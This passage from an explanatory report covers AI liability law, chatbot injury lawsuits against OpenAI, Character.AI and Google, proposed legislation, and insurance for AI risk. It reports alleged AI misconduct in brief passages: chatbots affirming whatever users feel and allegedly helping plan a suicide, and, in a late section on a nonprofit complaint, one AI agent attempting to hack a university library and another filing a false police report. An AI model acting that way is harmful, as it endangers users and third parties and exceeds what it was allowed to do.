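| Full liability, and it can pay in full | $500 million | $5 million | Yes, because it saves $3 million overall |
| Full liability, but it has only $100 million | $100 million | $1 million | No, because it would lose $1 million overall |

Economists call the last case the judgment-proof problem. Larkspur legally owes its victims $500 million but behaves as if the accident could cost it only $100 million. The safeguard would pay for itself only if Larkspur had at least $200 million to lose.

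Weak legal claims reduce a company's incentive to prevent harm, just as being unable to pay damages does. If the victims had only a 30% chance of winning, even a rich Larkspur would expect to pay $1.5 million and would leave the safeguard out. Legal fees and bad publicity strengthen that incentive, since a company bears them even when it wins.

### What a claimant has to prove

Under negligence law, Larkspur is liable if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Here the safeguard would cost $2 million and be expected to prevent $5 million in harm, so leaving it out would probably be negligent.

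Product liability concerns the product rather than the company's behaviour. A claimant has to show a defect, such as an unreasonably dangerous design or a missing warning. In many states the claimant can then win without proving that anyone was careless, although disputes about design often depend on whether a safer design was feasible.

Strict liability in its fullest form makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it wasn't careless and its product had no defect. Courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. It would matter most if Larkspur had taken every reasonable precaution and an accident happened anyway. Larkspur would then have to cover losses that negligence law would leave with the victims, which would give it a reason to look for better safeguards or keep the model off the market.

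Claimants usually combine several legal theories. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn. They plead each claim in both strict liability and negligence, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*.

### Where claims can fail

Causation is hardest to prove when a person's decision comes between the model and the injury. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI argued that their son had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI is also defending a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

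That argument is weaker if the company had noticed the danger. Seven families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI in April 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), they allege that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the police. Similarly, Larkspur's failed twelfth test would be the patient's best evidence that the company could foresee the attack on the hospital. Liability, like a duty to disclose, can therefore discourage companies from looking for problems.

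Several parties may be at fault, and each can blame the others. Larkspur, for instance, could argue that the hospital failed to secure its network. Since January 2026, a California law has barred developers and users of AI from arguing that the system acted autonomously, but the patient would still have to prove that the model contributed to her injury.

Courts also haven't settled whether software counts as a product. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products, so a reader who follows bad advice in a book usually cannot sue the publisher for selling a defective product. In the petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), claimants try to avoid this problem by challenging ChatGPT's design, including its memory of intimate details, its human-like mannerisms and its tendency to affirm whatever users feel.

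Companies may also defend a chatbot's replies as free speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a dispute over this defence in a case about the Florida shooting, and the court does not seem to have ruled on it. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from most liability for what their users write, but it fits chatbots poorly because a chatbot writes its own replies.

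Contracts can stop a claim before a court considers any of this. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms sent most American disputes to arbitration, a private process without a jury, and generally limited damages to $100 or what the customer had paid in the past year, whichever was higher. A mother told a Senate hearing that September that Character.AI, a company that makes companion chatbots, had tried to hold her to similar terms, which her son had accepted at 15.

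Such clauses do not always work. A federal judge refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, though that case concerns competition rather than injury. The clauses also generally do not bind people who never agreed to them, such as a pupil shot by a ChatGPT user, so in this respect bystanders are in a better position than customers.

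### The main cases

#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots were responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The founders had returned to Google weeks earlier as part of a $2.7 billion deal (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

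In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims against Google. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. She also declined to rule, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The ruling was an early victory for claimants, but it was preliminary and came from one trial judge, so other courts do not have to follow it.

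No appeals court will review that ruling, because the parties settled. Character.AI agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

#### Raine v. OpenAI

The Raines sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They allege that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Proving this would support their argument that a safer design was feasible. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve.

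In February 2026, a California judge combined the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI and paused all 12 until a judge was assigned to manage them. OpenAI supported combining the cases, and the Raines opposed it. Handling the cases together avoids repeated work and conflicting rulings, but it can delay a family whose case was moving faster. The cases were still pending on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

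#### Other claims against developers

One of the combined cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court over his own death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the federal judge refused in April to wait for the state case, so two courts may reach different conclusions about the same chatbot conversations.

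Thirty more people who were at the Tumbler Ridge shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). In another case, a man alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Google is being sued over claims that its Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide (Common Dreams, 2026, *'Should Terrify All of Us'*).

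State attorneys general are also suing. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight states' main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. This charge avoids some of the difficulty of proving causation, because a state can generally win a deception case without showing that the product caused a particular death. Iowa also brought a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which concerns people who may never have used ChatGPT.

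### What the lawsuits made public

A lawsuit can force a company to answer questions. In the stage called discovery, each side must give the other relevant documents and make witnesses available for questioning under oath. If the patient's case reached discovery, her lawyers could demand a list of every test that Larkspur ran.

Most leading AI developers tell the public little about their training data, but copyright lawsuits can reveal more. In June 2025, a ruling in a lawsuit brought by authors disclosed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Anthropic later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle the case.

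The injury cases have revealed less about what companies knew. Much of what the public knows about Adam Raine's conversations comes from his parents, who found them on his phone. They allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI replied that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively, but it filed the fuller transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check that claim.

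Even when discovery succeeds, only the opposing lawyers may see the evidence. In a copyright case brought by news organisations, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations but required that they be kept confidential. Protecting the privacy of the people in those conversations is a good reason for confidentiality. Protecting trade secrets is another common reason, but a company can stretch it to cover embarrassing facts.

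A settlement can keep payments and evidence private. The public does not know what Character.AI and Google agreed to pay Garcia or what their internal documents would have shown at trial. *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (Patton, 2026) reports that Google also reached a confidential settlement in a case about YouTube and social media harm, a month before the trial. A family may reasonably prefer money and privacy to years in court, but other parents then lose information that could have protected their children.

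Lawsuits can still change a product without a verdict. CNN reports that after families sued Character.AI, the company directed users to mental health resources and stopped people under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. Senators were also pressuring the company, so the lawsuits may not fully explain the changes.

### When the company cannot pay

Character.AI also shows the limit in the third row of the earlier table. The company was once valued at more than $1 billion, but it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with $50 million to $100 million in assets. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

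Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. A buyer would then get the technology without the company's past liabilities, and people with claims would have to share what remained with the other creditors. Disney's opening bid was $20 million. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December.

The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the chief executive blaming legal, regulatory and operational problems, while Law360 reports that the company pointed to high development costs. Much of the company's talent had moved to Google before the first family sued. Garcia could seek money from Google only because she could argue that Google shared responsibility.

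Larger developers can pay for much larger accidents. Anthropic had $131 billion before it sold shares to the public, so a $500 million judgment would not bankrupt it. The limit on what a company can pay matters for small developers, including those that release powerful models for free, and for catastrophes that would ruin even the richest company.

### Attempts to change the rules

Some proposals would reduce liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their AI. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and the model's design specifications. Supporters can argue that a professional is well placed to check the output and that uncertain liability deters useful products. But the value of this exchange to the public depends on what developers disclose, and Larkspur's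 model card left out the failed test.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley took the opposite approach in September 2025 with the AI LEAD Act. It would define AI systems as products, let injured people sue in federal court and restrict contract terms that waive their rights. These changes would settle several of the disputes that now delay the families' cases. As of early December 2026, Congress does not seem to have passed either bill.

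In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

A revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness. If the technology is too complex for them to prove a defect, a court can presume one if they show that it is likely. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not discrimination or purely financial losses.

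#### Strict liability for the most dangerous uses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues that courts or legislatures should treat the development of some advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would then have to pay for the harm it caused, no matter how careful they had been. The case for this is strongest when victims cannot find out what precautions a company took, because they would no longer need to prove that those precautions were inadequate.

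Weil also wants courts to award extra damages when a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose a lapse at Larkspur causes $10 million of harm but had a substantial chance of causing $1 trillion. Nobody could collect $1 trillion after a catastrophe, so the court would make Larkspur pay for that risk after the smaller accident. But a judge or jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

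Critics of strict liability worry that it would discourage valuable products, since a developer would pay for all the harm but could not charge for all the benefits. Limiting strict liability to the most dangerous uses would reduce this problem, but legislators would have to decide which uses qualify. Strict liability also cannot make a company pay more than it has, so Weil would combine it with compulsory insurance.

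### How insurance could price risk

Suppose the law required Larkspur to insure itself for the full $500 million. Without the safeguard, an insurer would have to charge at least $5 million to cover its expected losses. With the safeguard, that part of the premium would disappear. Larkspur would therefore spend the $2 million on the safeguard, even though it has only $100 million of its own.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard exists and works. Otherwise Larkspur could leave it out, pay the same premium and save $2 million. An insurer therefore has a reason to demand test records and inspect security. It could ask for a list of every failed test, and might be able to cancel the policy if Larkspur gave a false answer. Larkspur would then have to answer questions from an insurer that could charge it more, although the public might never see the answers.

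Tomei and colleagues cite precedents in other industries. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, owners installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. Cyber insurers charge companies with poor security more or refuse to cover them. These examples show that insurance can change behaviour, but insurers know far more about storms than about AI. Insurers competing for customers may also ask them fewer questions.

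#### What insurers do now

Many insurers are trying to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let them remove harm caused by generative AI from the general liability policies most businesses buy. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" exclusion for AI in several kinds of professional and management cover.

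Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI, though this market is smaller. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla began offering policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when AI tools malfunction. That year, the startup AIUC also began combining insurance with audits against its own safety standard. This is close to the theory, because a company has to produce evidence to get cover. But these products mainly suit businesses worried about a faulty chatbot rather than developers worried about a catastrophe.

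Leading developers have much less insurance than they might need. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though another source said the amount was far lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay the authors.

#### Can anyone insure a catastrophe?

Insurers set prices by looking at past losses, and there are hardly any from catastrophic AI accidents. The expected loss from Larkspur's accident would be $500,000 if the chance of it were 0.1%, but $25 million if the chance were 5%. An insurer that could not tell which probability was right might charge for the worst case or refuse to sell a policy.

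Insurers also rely on accidents happening separately. One policy like Larkspur's has an expected loss of $5 million and a standard deviation of about $50 million. With 1,000 such policies, all unrelated, the total expected loss would be $5 billion and the standard deviation only about $1.6 billion, so the insurer could plan for its losses. But thousands of businesses build on the same models from a few leading developers. Tomei and colleagues warn that a flaw in one of these models could cause failures across many industries at once. In the worst case, all 1,000 policies would pay out together, for a total of $500 billion.

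Anthropic has likewise warned investors in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reports. Tomei and colleagues suggest spreading the risk further with catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a return but take their money if a specified disaster occurs. These bonds could raise more capital, but a payout that depends on a fixed trigger may not match the actual losses.

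The insurance scheme for American nuclear reactors offers a partial model for AI. Reactor operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, bringing total coverage to roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability at about that amount, so the public still bears the risk of greater damage. A similar scheme for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another's safety, because each would pay for the others' accidents. A government would also have to decide how much of the cost of a catastrophe the public should bear.

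### Which harms the law reaches

Lawsuits work best when there is a victim with a serious injury, a record of what the AI did, and a company that can pay. The chatbot cases often have all three. The writers' copyright case against Anthropic was even better suited to a lawsuit, because lawyers could list about 500,000 books and copyright law sets damages for each one without proof of financial loss.

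Lawsuits rarely make companies pay for harm that affects many people slightly, such as a general loss of trust in the news, because no individual loses enough to justify hiring a lawyer. Courts are also reluctant to award damages for a risk that has not yet injured anyone, so companies rarely pay for near misses, even though these may be the best warning of something worse.

Four nonprofits are testing that limit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in San Francisco in November, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of endangering the public at large. The groups ask for a court order rather than damages. Their evidence includes one AI agent's attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and another's false report to the Philadelphia police.

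The claimants will first have to show that they have a right to sue. California's unfair competition law requires private claimants to have lost money or property, though the state's highest court has accepted that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to fight an unlawful practice. If they do show it, a judge would have to decide what the companies must do differently, which legislators and regulators have struggled to settle.

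The complaint also relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors about insurance and its chief executive's public estimate of the odds of disaster. Securities law gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep warning its investors, but a developer still in private hands has no such duty, and its lawyers may advise it to say less.
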